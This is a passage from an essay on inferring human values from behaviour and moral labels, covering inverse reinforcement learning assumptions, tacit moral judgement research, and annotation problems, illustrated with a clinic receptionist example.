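Nobody at the clinic would believe that the receptionist is trying to endanger patients and failing every time. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people routinely judge what others want and often reach the same answer. They conclude that people must share assumptions that come from neither observation nor a preference for simplicity, which they call "normative assumptions". They hope that a small number of these would be enough for a machine to judge what people want.

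The most common model of how people choose is noisy rationality. A person chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(β·r), where r is the action's reward and β, a positive number, sets how reliably she picks the better option. Because β is positive and finite, the model excludes an anti-rational agent, who would favour worse options, but allows for occasional mistakes. This approach can work well on a large scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a system that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. The model may suit route choice because most travellers are presumably trying to reach their destination and know roughly how to get there.

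The assumption fails when mistakes are systematic. Suppose the mistaken receptionist declines nine calls in ten because the check-in screen keeps listing patients as gone. Under noisy rationality with β = 1, the algorithm infers that she values declining more than answering, by ln 9, or about 2.2. She would in fact rather answer, but more calls like these would make the algorithm more confident that she prefers to decline.

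A learner could instead try to infer a person's mistakes from data. In the simulations of *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), methods that learned the demonstrator's bias did better overall than methods that assumed the demonstrator was optimal or noisily rational. But this kind of learning needs some information besides the behaviour itself. The method in *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains on behaviour paired with known rewards, so somebody must already know what some of the people wanted. The method in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) recovered simulated drivers' habits of attention, given a reward that the researchers supplied.

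The model of the person will never be perfect, as *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) acknowledges, but it may not have to be. In the simulations of *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward when certain conditions were likely to hold. A bias can even help if the learner knows about it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent avoids a dangerous hole regardless of which of two prizes it prefers, while an over-optimistic agent heads for its favourite and so reveals its preference.

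These assumptions raise a moral problem as well as a technical one. If the protective receptionist also refuses to speak to a police officer with a legitimate reason to ask, someone has to decide whether that is a mistake or part of what she values. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that judgements of what is rational differ between cultures, between people in the same culture and even within one person over time. A system built on the developer's answer may "correct" a habit she would defend.

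### Options the person did not have

A choice is evidence about someone's values only in relation to the alternatives. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) models the probability of choosing c from a set of options C as exp(β·r(c)) divided by the sum of exp(β·r(c′)) over every option c′ in C, where r is the reward of an option and β is how reliably the person chooses options with higher reward. Records of behaviour usually contain c but not C, so the learner has to guess which other options the person had.

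In one example, a shop stocks two packs of peanuts. A shopper notices only the expensive one, because of its flashy packaging, and buys it. A robot that assumes she compared both packs infers that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. Even a full inventory of the shop would mislead the robot, because it would list the cheaper pack without recording that she never noticed it.

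A wrong guess about which options a person had can reverse the inferred value. Suppose the receptionist has to call the patient to the phone and can only shout across the waiting room. She could shout the patient's full name, but she shouts only the first name to protect the patient's privacy. If the learner's list of options leaves out the full name but includes walking over and passing a note, then shouting the first name is the least private option on the list, and the learner infers that she wants the whole room to know.

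Freedman and colleagues tested such errors with simulated people and robots on grids containing a goal and patches of lava. The simulated person chose the best route from one list, and the robot interpreted that choice as if it came from a different list. When the best route overall was missing from the person's list but the robot's list included everything the person had considered, the robot's average loss was 0.23. It rose to 2.06 when the person had also considered routes that the robot's list left out, because the person's choice could then be the worst on the robot's list. Many cases were harmless, however, and the median loss was zero for every type of error. Freedman and colleagues also prove that the errors cancel out on average if the person would make the same choice from either list and each list is equally likely to be the person's or the robot's.

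The researchers suggest giving the robot a long list of possible options, which makes the worst mistake, a reversed inference, less likely. But a long list can lead to milder mistakes, and the peanut robot went wrong because its list was too long. The researchers mostly drew the lists for these grids at random, so the trade-off could be different elsewhere.

People overlook features as well as options. In the method from *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the person is asked for more demonstrations while paying attention to the features she seems to have neglected. The method then uses separate settings for how reliably she took each feature into account in the old and new demonstrations. At the clinic, that would mean asking the receptionist to handle some practice calls while thinking about who might overhear.

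### Altruism inferred from a cooking game

In *Culturally-attuned AI* (PLOS ONE, 2025), Oliveira, Li and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning to infer how much people from two cultural groups valued helping. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Participants played a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which each player cooks onion soup for points in 60-second rounds. The other cook was a computer program, though participants did not know this. It had further to walk for onions and signalled for help. Participants could leave an onion on a "bridge" between the two kitchens, but this took time away from their own soup.

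The software logged the layout of the board, both players' actions, the time and the scores. In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered, and White participants 0.14. Sharing varied much more within each group than between the two, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21 respectively.

The researchers cut the first-round logs into 2,958 short sequences, each running from picking up an onion to putting it down, and 476 of these ended at the bridge. They then trained a reward function for each group on hand-chosen features, such as the player's position and whether the other cook had an onion. On a scale where onions in one's own pot were worth 1, the other cook's having an onion was worth 0.27 for the Latino group and 0.08 for the White group. The order of the two groups stayed the same in six new kitchen layouts and, after the researchers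 replaced "onion" with "resource" by hand, in a different game where a simulated agent could give money to a poorer one. An agent that had only memorised movements around the first kitchen could not have carried the difference over to these new settings.

But no people played the donation game, so the study does not show whether the two groups would differ in it as their agents did. Participants received a flat payment, so giving away an onion lost them only points. The groups also differed in gender balance, with men making up 48 per cent of the Latino group and 22 per cent of the White group. Oliveira and colleagues report that men shared more, and that this effect was twice the size of the cultural one. On those figures, gender could account for roughly a third to a half of the raw difference between the groups. The cultural difference remained significant when the researchers controlled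 for gender, but they trained the reward functions without adjusting for it.

The reward of 0.27 summarises what the players did, but they could have had several motives. A participant who shared may have cared about the other cook, hoped for a favour in return, guessed what the researchers wanted to see, or treated the call for help as part of the game. Someone expecting a favour would stop giving to a partner who could never repay it, while someone who cared might not. Participants whose partner had helped them in the second round shared more in the third, perhaps out of gratitude or because they had only then understood what the bridge was for. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only behaviour, and not what participants believed or intended towards the other cook. They could have asked participants about their motives, although people are often poor judges of their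 own reasons.

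## Moral judgement that people cannot put into words

When asked about their motives, people can report only the ones they can name. The receptionist knew something about the worrying caller's voice, but she could say only that "he sounded off".

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this sort of knowledge tacit. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts from the observation that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist keeps her balance without knowing how, and may even have a mistaken theory of it. Polanyi explains this by distinguishing what a person attends to from what she relies on to do so. Someone who recognises a friend attends to the face and relies on details of the eyes and mouth. She can't rely on a detail and examine it at the same moment, just as a player who looks at the bat misses the ball. So she can say whose face it is, but can say only vaguely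 how she knows.

Adding more fields to a form may not capture what people cannot put into words. Polanyi describes a British police file of 550 facial characteristics, from which a witness picked the eyes, lips and chin that best matched a suspect. He notes that the resulting picture could serve only as one clue among others. Even a photograph can leave out what a person relies on to recognise someone. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised the man only in a film of him walking about.

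Much of what a record omits could be put into words, so it is not tacit in this sense. If the receptionist knew that the caller had shouted at staff last week and didn't bother to type it, she left it unstated. If a colleague had told her this in confidence, she may be keeping it secret. Her refusal might also draw on ten years of dealings with the patient's family, which she could recount but not in a log entry. She would share these facts if given a good reason, a promise of confidentiality or enough time, but none of these would help her describe what she heard in the caller's voice.

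People can be conscious of using tacit knowledge. Polanyi's example is a skier who is intensely aware of controlling his whole body but could not state the principles that keep him upright. Tacit knowledge can also be put into words later, at least in part. Someone who films a skilled worker, for example, may identify some of the movements involved. Whether a judgement is tacit therefore depends on who is making it and when.

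### Three principles of harm

To show that a moral judgement is tacit, researchers have to establish what it depends on and then find out whether the person who made it can say what that is. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) did both for three principles in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*. The action principle holds that causing harm by acting is worse than causing it by failing to act. The intention principle holds that harm intended as a means to a goal is worse than harm foreseen as a side effect. The contact principle holds that harm is worse when it involves touching the victim.

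The researchers wrote 18 pairs of scenarios, six for each principle, with one difference between the scenarios in each pair. In one scenario, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge in front of a runaway boxcar, so that his body slows it and five people survive. In another, Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar onto a side track and, as a side effect, drops a man in front of it. In both cases one person dies and five live, but only Evan needs the man to be hit to save the five. In a third scenario, Frank does what Evan does but pushes the man by hand.

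On a website, 332 people rated each act from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). The average ratings differed in the predicted direction for all 18 pairs, and the difference was statistically significant for 17. The website then showed each participant up to five pairs that they had judged in line with one of the principles, reminded them which case they had found more permissible, and asked them to explain why. The table gives the share of the 526 usable explanations that had each feature. An explanation could have more than one.

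| Feature of the explanation | Action | Intention | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts for the person's own ratings | 81% | 32% | 60% |
| Offers a principle that does not fit the ratings | 6% | 16% | 10% |
| Expresses uncertainty about how to justify them | 5% | 22% | 4% |
| Denies that the two cases differ morally | 2% | 17% | 13% |
| Claims a slip, or adds facts not in the story | 10% | 29% | 32% |

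Most people could state the action principle, but when ratings fitted the intention principle, about a third of the explanations accounted for them. Participants could often identify the contact principle but were less willing to endorse it, and one admitted being "fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive than the man-pushing". Cushman and colleagues suggest that these people judged by intuition, worked out afterwards what had swayed them, and then rejected it. People who can state a principle did not necessarily use it in reasoning, and even the explanations of the action principle could have come after the judgement.

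A possible weakness is that participants explained only ratings that happened to fit a principle. In five of the six intention pairs, the average difference was half a point or less on the seven-point scale. Someone who carelessly gave Dennis a 4 and Evan a 3 would have had no principle to report. The gap between the three principles remained when the researchers controlled for the average size of the difference in each pair, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though it could account for some of the failures to state a principle.

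*A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007), a larger web study, concentrated on the intention principle, which philosophers call the doctrine of double effect. Most of its participants also failed to give justifications that could account for their judgements. The principle was tacit for most participants, but philosophers have stated and argued over it for centuries.

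The knowledge that people cannot put into words may not be specifically moral. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the distinctions between acting and omitting, and between means and side effects, also affect how people represent non-moral events, and gave evidence that these representations produce the pattern in moral judgements. If so, a participant who rates Evan's act as worse than Dennis's may be using an ordinary sense of what somebody did on purpose, without a separate rule about harm.

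### Moral dumbfounding

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt made a broader claim in *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail* (2001). He proposed the social intuitionist model, in which quick intuitions cause moral judgements and slower reasoning follows if someone asks for it. An intuition is a judgement that appears in the mind without any awareness of the steps that led to it, whereas a person who is reasoning is conscious of at least some of the steps. Haidt compares the person giving reasons to a lawyer building a case, rather than to a judge looking for the truth, as in earlier theories. The model is social because the reasons serve mainly to influence other people's intuitions. It describes how people judge, not how they should, and Haidt offered it as a plausible alternative to the earlier theories, not an established fact.

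Haidt's best-known example is a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people condemn them and mention inbreeding or emotional damage, which the story seems to rule out. He reports that many eventually say something like "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong." He and his colleagues use the term moral dumbfounding for when people stubbornly keep a moral judgement but are puzzled that they can't give reasons for it.

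The evidence for this famous result was thin. It came from a departmental report, *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000), on interviews with 31 students at the University of Virginia. An interviewer played devil's advocate with those who disapproved, pointing out that nobody had been harmed. The share who thought the siblings' act was acceptable rose from 20 to 32 per cent, so about two-thirds still condemned it. A doctoral thesis, *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* (2018), described the study as the only direct evidence for the phenomenon.

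*The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) argues that the students did have reasons. Royzman and his colleagues first asked 24 undergraduates to rate how believable parts of the story were, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average rating was 83 for the siblings keeping their secret, but only 25 for their relationship not suffering and 20 for there being no bad consequences for anyone. A reader who doesn't believe that the act was harmless can consistently condemn it as harmful.

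Royzman and colleagues then repeated the interview with 28 students, of whom 21 disapproved of the act. None of the 19 who heard the devil's advocate changed their minds. Fifteen of the 21 chose the option that they had no strong reason but just felt the act was wrong, so they appeared dumbfounded. But all 21 then said they could not believe that the act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the conflict, the students questioned about it agreed that they had been wrong to withdraw their reasons. Most explained that they had felt pressed to do so or thought they had to answer as if no harm could occur. They could put their reasons into words, but the interviewer had discouraged them from doing so.

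A third study counted people as dumbfounded only if they accepted that the siblings did no harm, held that harmless acts are not wrong, and still condemned the act. Of 53 students, 14 met the first two conditions, and three of those sincerely disapproved. Two of the three changed either their verdict or their principle when they saw the inconsistency, which left one student, about 2 per cent of the sample, dumbfounded.

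That estimate probably understates how often judgement precedes reasons, because it excludes anyone who expected harm, even those who expected it only because they had already condemned the act. Royzman and colleagues concede that this may have happened with many of their students, but reply that a belief formed this way is still a genuine reason. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the reason produced the verdict. According to the lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding*, Haidt and Björklund reported in 2008 that occupying people's conscious attention with another task made them more dumbfounded without changing their judgements. The intuitionist model would predict this, but distracted people might also struggle to explain a verdict they had previously reasoned out.

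The dumbfounding interviews therefore give weaker support for tacit moral judgement than Cushman and colleagues' scenario pairs. An interviewer who hears no good reason for condemning Julie and Mark doesn't know what the condemnation depends on. In the Evan and Dennis pair, the researchers knew which fact differed between the scenarios, so they could check whether a participant's explanation accounted for the difference in ratings.

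### Reasons for answers that people did not give

People can explain a choice fluently and still be wrong about what caused it. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes shoppers who picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent of shoppers chose the one on the far right and 12 per cent the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices using plausible theories about why someone would choose that way, rather than by observing their own minds, and that these theories are sometimes correct.

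A Swedish experiment extended this to moral opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a scale from 1 to 9. Some people rated general principles, and others rated statements about current controversies, such as whether governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. The statements were on a clipboard, with a lightly glued slip covering part of the first page. When participants turned the page over, the slip stuck to the back of the board and exposed two statements that meant the opposite of the ones they had rated. Someone who had strongly agreed that surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to agree strongly that it should be permitted. The experimenters asked participants to read some of the statements aloud and explain their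 ratings.

Participants corrected slightly under half of the reversed statements, and 69 per cent of participants accepted at least one. Three raters who did not know the original answers read transcripts of the explanations, and all three agreed that 53 per cent of participants had argued at least once for the opposite of the view they had given minutes earlier. Indifference doesn't fully explain this, because participants also missed 31 per cent of the reversals when their original answer was at an extreme end of the scale.

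Hall and colleagues call the effect choice blindness. It shows that people can give coherent reasons for verdicts they never reached, so an interface that collects annotators' reasons cannot treat a coherent reason as proof of how an annotator reached a verdict. The experiment doesn't show how often people's explanations of unaltered answers are wrong. It also fits awkwardly with Haidt's model because, as Hall and colleagues point out, if strong gut feelings had produced the original answers, the reversed ones should have felt wrong. Some of these participants may have had no settled opinion about surveillance, in which case their ratings expressed no tacit knowledge.

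### Whether tacit judgement can be learned from data

From such findings one might conclude that a machine could never learn this part of morality from records. The argument has three premises:

1. Some moral judgements rest on knowledge that people cannot state.
2. Nobody can record what people cannot state.
3. A system cannot learn from data what nobody has recorded.

If all three are true, no dataset can teach a system these judgements.

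Cushman and colleagues' results support the first premise, at least for the intention principle and for most of the people they tested, but count against the second. Most participants could not state the principle, yet the researchers detected it in their ratings. When a participant rates Evan's act lower than Dennis's, her ratings are evidence of whatever distinguishes the two cases for her, and her ratings of the next pair add to that evidence. The second premise is therefore true of a description of the knowledge, which nobody can write down until someone has one, but false of the evidence for that knowledge.

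The researchers already had the principle in mind and built the pairs to test it. A system trained on a collection of moral verdicts would have to find the pattern without that help, but systems do find patterns that nobody described to them. Most English speakers would say "a big red ball" and never "a red big ball", though few could give the rule for ordering the adjectives. A language model learns the order from ordinary text because the text contains many correctly ordered phrases, even though their writers were not thinking about a rule.

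Polanyi's account of teaching also contradicts the third premise. He says that medical students cannot learn diagnosis from textbooks alone and have to practise at the bedside under a teacher's guidance. The teacher points to instances, and the pupil has to make an intelligent effort to find what they have in common. A pupil who succeeds has discovered something that the teacher could not tell him. A teacher who cannot state what she knows may therefore still be able to pass it on through examples. Polanyi was describing people, and his account doesn't establish that a neural network makes the same kind of effort.

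A learner can acquire a judgement this way only if the examples include the cue to which the person responds. Fuchs could not have taught anyone to recognise his accomplice's walk from still photographs, however many he labelled. The examples also have to be numerous and varied enough to separate that cue from others that usually accompany it. If either condition fails, a tacit judgement is lost, whereas a person who can explain a judgement can make up for poor examples by stating the rule.

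### The caller's tone of voice

Suppose the receptionist, without realising it, distrusts callers who pause before the patient's name and then hurry through the rest of the sentence. Neither habit bothers her on its own. She is happy to help an elderly aunt who pauses to look for her glasses, and a brother who talks fast because he is on his lunch break.

If the log contains only typed questions, it omits the pauses and hurried speech that she heard. A transcript that marks pauses but not speed would still omit the hurry. A sound recording preserves both, so a network trained on recordings could learn to refuse the callers she would refuse, even though neither she nor the engineers identified that combination.

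It could do so only if the log included callers like the aunt and the brother. If everyone in the log who paused also hurried, the network might learn to refuse anyone who pauses, and it would then turn the aunt away. Real voices make this harder because they vary in many ways. Ten features that are each either present or absent give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, so a log of 100 calls would include fewer than a tenth of them. A network doesn't need examples of every combination, but it has to extend the pattern to those missing from the log, and it may judge them differently than she would.

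The receptionist can still help without explaining herself. Engineers could make pairs of recordings that differ only in a pause or in speed, and ask her which callers sound wrong to her. Cushman and colleagues similarly varied one fact at a time. Her answers would supply the missing variety. They might also reveal the combination she responds to, and the engineers could then put her judgement into words.

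She may be reacting to something other than danger, however. If she is uneasy about callers with a certain accent and doesn't know it, her refusals will reflect that too, and a network would learn it as readily as the pause. The clinic cannot tell skill from prejudice by her answers alone. It would need to know which callers were a threat, and it rarely learns this about people she turned away. She might not find the prejudice by examining her own reasons, just as the shoppers overlooked the position of the stockings.

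### Dreyfus on ethical skill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of artificial intelligence, would have thought that recordings left out something more basic. He and his brother Stuart described five stages of skill: novice, advanced beginner, competent, proficient and expert. A novice driver changes gear at a speed the instructor has given him, while an expert responds to the sound of the engine and the feel of the road without consulting any rule. In *Towards a Phenomenology of Ethical Expertise* (1991), the brothers argued that most of ethical life works this way. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg had placed reasoning from abstract principles at the top of moral development, but the Dreyfuses thought an expert needs principles mainly when her usual responses fail.

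On this view, people become experts by being involved. They act, see how things turn out and feel satisfaction or regret, which shapes how they see the next situation. A receptionist who once told the wrong man where a patient was, and then saw how the patient reacted, would listen differently afterwards. A system that receives only her later decisions has had no such experience, and it has nothing at stake when it answers.

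The system could still copy her on familiar calls. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), the Dreyfus brothers, whose main complaint about earlier programs had been their reliance on rules, accepted that neural networks could learn from examples without them. But they still worried about new cases. There are many ways to generalize from any set of examples, and people agree on the sensible one because they have similar bodies, needs, emotions and upbringings. A network without these might generalize in a way that everyone finds absurd.

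Chess, one of the brothers' favourite examples of intuitive skill, gives some reason to doubt that involvement is necessary. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero became stronger than any human player by playing against itself, without a body or any feelings of regret. But a chess position contains everything relevant to the next move, and the rules determine who has won. Records of ethical choices meet neither condition, so AlphaZero's success shows that a machine can acquire intuitive skill without a body, but not that it can acquire moral judgement from a clinic's log.

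A learner can also copy a skill without acquiring it the way the first person did. The receptionist may have learned through regret to notice a certain kind of pause, but a network can learn the connection between that pause and her refusal without having regretted anything. Over the telephone, she has no more access to the caller's body than the network does. If her stomach tightens at his voice, it is reacting to a sound that is also on the recording.

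People also disagree about who counts as an expert in ethics, which has no equivalent of a chess rating, and responding without hesitation does not show that someone is one. Relatives whom the receptionist turns away may reasonably want to know why, and "an expert would see it" does not tell them. Cushman and colleagues' participants could at least reconsider the contact principle once they had put it into words. The Dreyfuses might reply that volunteers rating boxcar dilemmas on a website are a poor sample of ethical skill, since hardly anyone has practised for such cases.

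Their point about new cases is harder to dismiss. Suppose a woman who cannot speak calls the clinic using a device that reads out what she types in a flat voice, with a long pause before each sentence. The receptionist would probably realise within seconds that the pauses come from typing and stop reading anything into them. A network trained only on the receptionist's past calls would have no basis for ignoring the pauses. A network also trained on a lot of text about disability and telephones might ignore them, even without a body, but it would have learned to do so from that text and not from the call records.

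## What a moral label does not say about the annotator's judgement

The receptionist heard the caller, chose her own words and faced the consequences. Suppose the clinic now pays annotators to read its log and mark each of her answers "fine" or "wrong". They follow instructions the clinic wrote, and nothing happens to them if they are mistaken. They judge each answer from a line of text, so they don't know anything about the call that the log omits.

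A moral label also leaves out the annotator's own part in the judgement. When an annotator reads that a caller asked for a patient and the receptionist said yes, she has to imagine the caller, work out what the clinic means by "wrong" and reach a verdict. The clinic would store only her verdict, "fine", and not the caller she imagined, the question she thought she was answering or her reason. According to *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024), annotators make assumptions about a text's speaker, purpose and audience from their own background. A system trained on their labels therefore learns how bystanders read the text, which may differ from what the writer meant or how the recipient understood it.

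### The question behind the label

The clinic could ask its annotators "Did the receptionist tell an outsider that the patient was here?" or "Did she break the confidentiality rule?" If the rule simply forbids telling outsiders, both questions should get the same answers. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people answer such pairs of questions the same way.

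The researchers wrote four short codes, for office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in an apartment building and comments in an online forum. Each code listed three features, any of which broke it. According to a University of Toronto summary, the dog code prohibited dogs that were large, not well groomed or aggressive. The researchers collected 2,000 photographs or comments for each code. Twenty crowdworkers looked at each item without seeing the code and said whether each feature was present. The researchers counted a violation if a worker saw any of the three. Another 20 workers saw the code, judged whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their verdict.

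More items were counted as violations when workers answered only about features. The average difference was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. The two groups gave significantly different verdicts on 37.8 per cent of the meal photographs and 3.5 per cent of the forum comments. The difference was usually larger for items whose features the workers had disagreed about, and 63 per cent of such meals got significantly different verdicts.

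Some of this difference could arise because three questions give workers three chances to make a mistake. A worker who wrongly reports each absent feature 5 per cent of the time would produce a violation in 14 per cent of harmless cases. But workers who knew the rule also reported 11 of the 12 features less often when the researchers compared the features one at a time. Someone who has just judged that a dog breaks no rule has little reason to tick "large", but in a smaller check, whether workers gave the verdict before or after assessing the features made no significant difference.

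Context could also explain the difference, since a worker who sees a dress code knows that the clothes are for an office. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore told a third group about the setting but not the rule. In all four settings, this group's answers still differed from those of the workers who judged violations. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation. Calling a medium-sized dog large only misdescribes it, but deciding that it breaks the rules may leave somebody without a home. This fits the results, but the experiment did not measure what the workers were worried about.

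The researchers then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against the verdicts of people who had judged the rule directly. Classifiers trained on features were less accurate and more often found violations where people saw none. Their accuracy fell by about as much as it would from corrupting 20 to 40 per cent of the training labels, or from discarding 50 to 95 per cent of the data. In these comparisons, the researchers treated the direct verdicts as correct. A strict landlord might object that any large dog breaks the code, and that the lenient workers misapplied it. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open which procedure is right, but a developer who wants a system to judge as people do would have to ask people for their judgements directly.

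The experiment's rules deliberately avoided anything that depended on a person's intentions, so the experiment is simpler than most moral cases. In Cushman's scenarios, outcomes mattered much more to blame than to wrongness, so "How wrong was it?" and "How much blame does she deserve?" are not interchangeable questions. The Commonsense Norm Bank nevertheless combines verdicts from datasets whose annotators answered different questions.

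Developers increasingly use language models as annotators, and the wording of the question affects the models' answers too. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), models allowed for personal preference in 32.6 per cent of their answers about what they would do themselves, but only 15.3 per cent of their answers about what is socially appropriate. The difference was smaller for people.

Even if the question were stored with the label, a model might answer a different one. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) reports tests of nine models on five collections of online text, each with its own definition of "toxic", "hateful" or "offensive". Models did better when their own explanation of the concept was close to the collection's definition. When a model got an item wrong, better instructions corrected the error only 34.8 per cent of the time. Models moved towards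 a definition that the researchers supplied, even when it was wrong for the task, and were about as confident as before. Toxicity is related to moral wrongness but not the same, and "wrong" has at least as many meanings for a model to confuse.

### The same verdict for different reasons

Annotators who give the same answer may have different reasons for it. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, collected reasons along with verdicts for 500 items from ETHICS, 100 from each of its five parts. They chose items where the answer seemed to depend on a moral consideration and not just on general knowledge. Three annotators from a pool of five judged each item. Annotators who found an everyday action morally wrong also ticked one or more of ten principles, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth, keeping promises and showing respect.

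Each item in the duty part pairs an obligation with an excuse. Annotators marked the excuse reasonable or unreasonable, then chose their main reason from four options: impossible to fulfil, irrelevant, morally right or morally wrong. If they saw a moral issue, they could also tick principles from the list of ten.

The researchers compared ticked principles using Jaccard overlap, the number of principles that both annotators ticked divided by the number that at least one of them ticked. If one annotator ticks harm and respect, and another ticks harm and truth-telling, they share one principle out of three, an overlap of 0.33. The table gives the average overlap for principles and the plain rate of agreement for the main ground.

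| Reason | People with each other | Frontier models with each other | People with models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday actions | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
| Principles, excuses | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |
| Main ground, excuses | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.537 |

The annotators agreed on 88.1 per cent of verdicts, so a dataset of verdicts would hide most of their differences over principles. Comparing that figure with the 0.265 overlap in principles exaggerates the contrast, because two people guessing between two verdicts would agree about half the time, while two people ticking at random from a list of ten principles would seldom match. Still, the overlap means that when two annotators explained what was wrong with an excuse, they typically shared only about a quarter of the principles they had ticked between them.

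Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, which newer models have since replaced, matched the majority verdict on 88 to 89 per cent of items. Their principles overlapped with people's only slightly less than people's overlapped with each other's, which on its own is weak evidence that people and models differ. The models' main grounds differed from people's in a consistent direction, which is stronger evidence. People most often called an excuse "irrelevant" (37.9 per cent of their answers), while the three models most often chose "morally wrong" (57 per cent).

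One item asks whether the driver isn't supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth, and the excuse is "No because I stole this car". All three annotators rejected the excuse, and two marked it irrelevant, since stealing a car does not release anyone from paying a toll. Every model also rejected it, but marked it morally wrong. The models had apparently responded to the theft, which is the most serious thing in the sentence but has little to do with the toll. The difference could matter for an excuse like "I can't drive you, someone stole my car", which also mentions a theft but is a good excuse. Machidon and colleagues did not test whether the models would mishandle such cases, and a model that chooses the wrong reason for rejecting one excuse may well judge the next one correctly.

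The researchers told annotators and models to assume ordinary circumstances unless the item stated otherwise, and not to add hypothetical facts. This presumably kept most of them from assuming that the driver had stolen the car to reach a hospital. But people still have to decide for themselves what is ordinary. In another item, a seller claims to deserve good advertising from a customer after selling him a nice truck. All the annotators labelled this reasonable, and none of the three frontier models did. Machidon and colleagues think the annotators judged the advertising to be a fair return for a good deal, while the models' labels depended on whether the seller was formally entitled to it. The difference may also lie in how they interpreted "advertising", with the annotators taking it to mean a kind word to the neighbours and the models something more like a marketing campaign.

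An instruction to assume ordinary circumstances also limits what the labels can be used for. An annotator who follows it and marks a receptionist's "yes" as fine has not judged the case where the person asking is a violent former partner. If the dataset stores the label without the instruction, a developer can easily apply the label to that case too.

Machidon and colleagues warn that the reasons people and models express by ticking a list may not be what caused their verdicts. The people in the Swedish park defended opinions they had never held, which is reason for the same caution about human annotators. A printed list may also suggest principles that an annotator would not have thought of alone. Machidon's team acknowledges that all five annotators share a broadly Central European background and that the items were hand-picked, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. Few other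 evaluations would have revealed such differences. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that existing evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgements.

### Different facts or different values

Annotators also disagree about verdicts, and the labels do not show why. Suppose five annotators read the entry in which a caller asks whether a patient is there and the receptionist says yes. Three mark her answer "fine" and two mark it "wrong". Perhaps all five think the receptionist may tell a daughter but not a stranger, and they pictured different callers. Or perhaps they all pictured the patient's daughter, but disagree about whether a daughter needs the patient's permission. The clinic could find out by saying who the caller is and asking again.

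| What the entry states | If they had pictured different callers | If they hold different values |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the caller | 3 fine, 2 wrong | 3 fine, 2 wrong |
| The caller is her daughter | 5 fine | 3 fine, 2 wrong |
| The caller is a stranger | 5 wrong | 5 wrong |

A majority vote on the original entry gives "fine" whichever explanation is true. If the annotators pictured different callers, all five would reject that label for a call from a stranger. In that case, the vote shows only which caller comes to mind more readily, and hiring 50 more annotators would only make that measurement more precise.

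If the annotators disagree because they hold different values, more facts about the daughter's call will not settle the disagreement, and a majority vote adopts the larger group's view. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* treats this as an unstated moral choice by developers, because a majority vote gives every annotator equal weight. A clinic might have good reason to give patients more say than crowdworkers, or to ask someone who knows the law on confidentiality. Preference learning raises a similar issue when it fits one score to comparisons from many people.

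Developers can also discard items on which annotators disagree, as the ETHICS researchers did. This avoids storing a label that two out of five annotators reject, but it tends to remove cases in which a missing fact would have changed the verdict. A model trained on the remaining items would have few examples of descriptions too short to judge from.

### Measuring doubt separately from disagreement

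Asking again about every entry with every possible caller would be expensive. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) tried to work out from the ratings whether an item needs more context or more discussion. Their annotators marked a range of acceptable ratings on a scale, instead of the single point most tools ask for. An item's ambiguity score is the average width of these ranges, so it is high when individual annotators are unsure. Its disagreement score is high when different people's ranges don't overlap.

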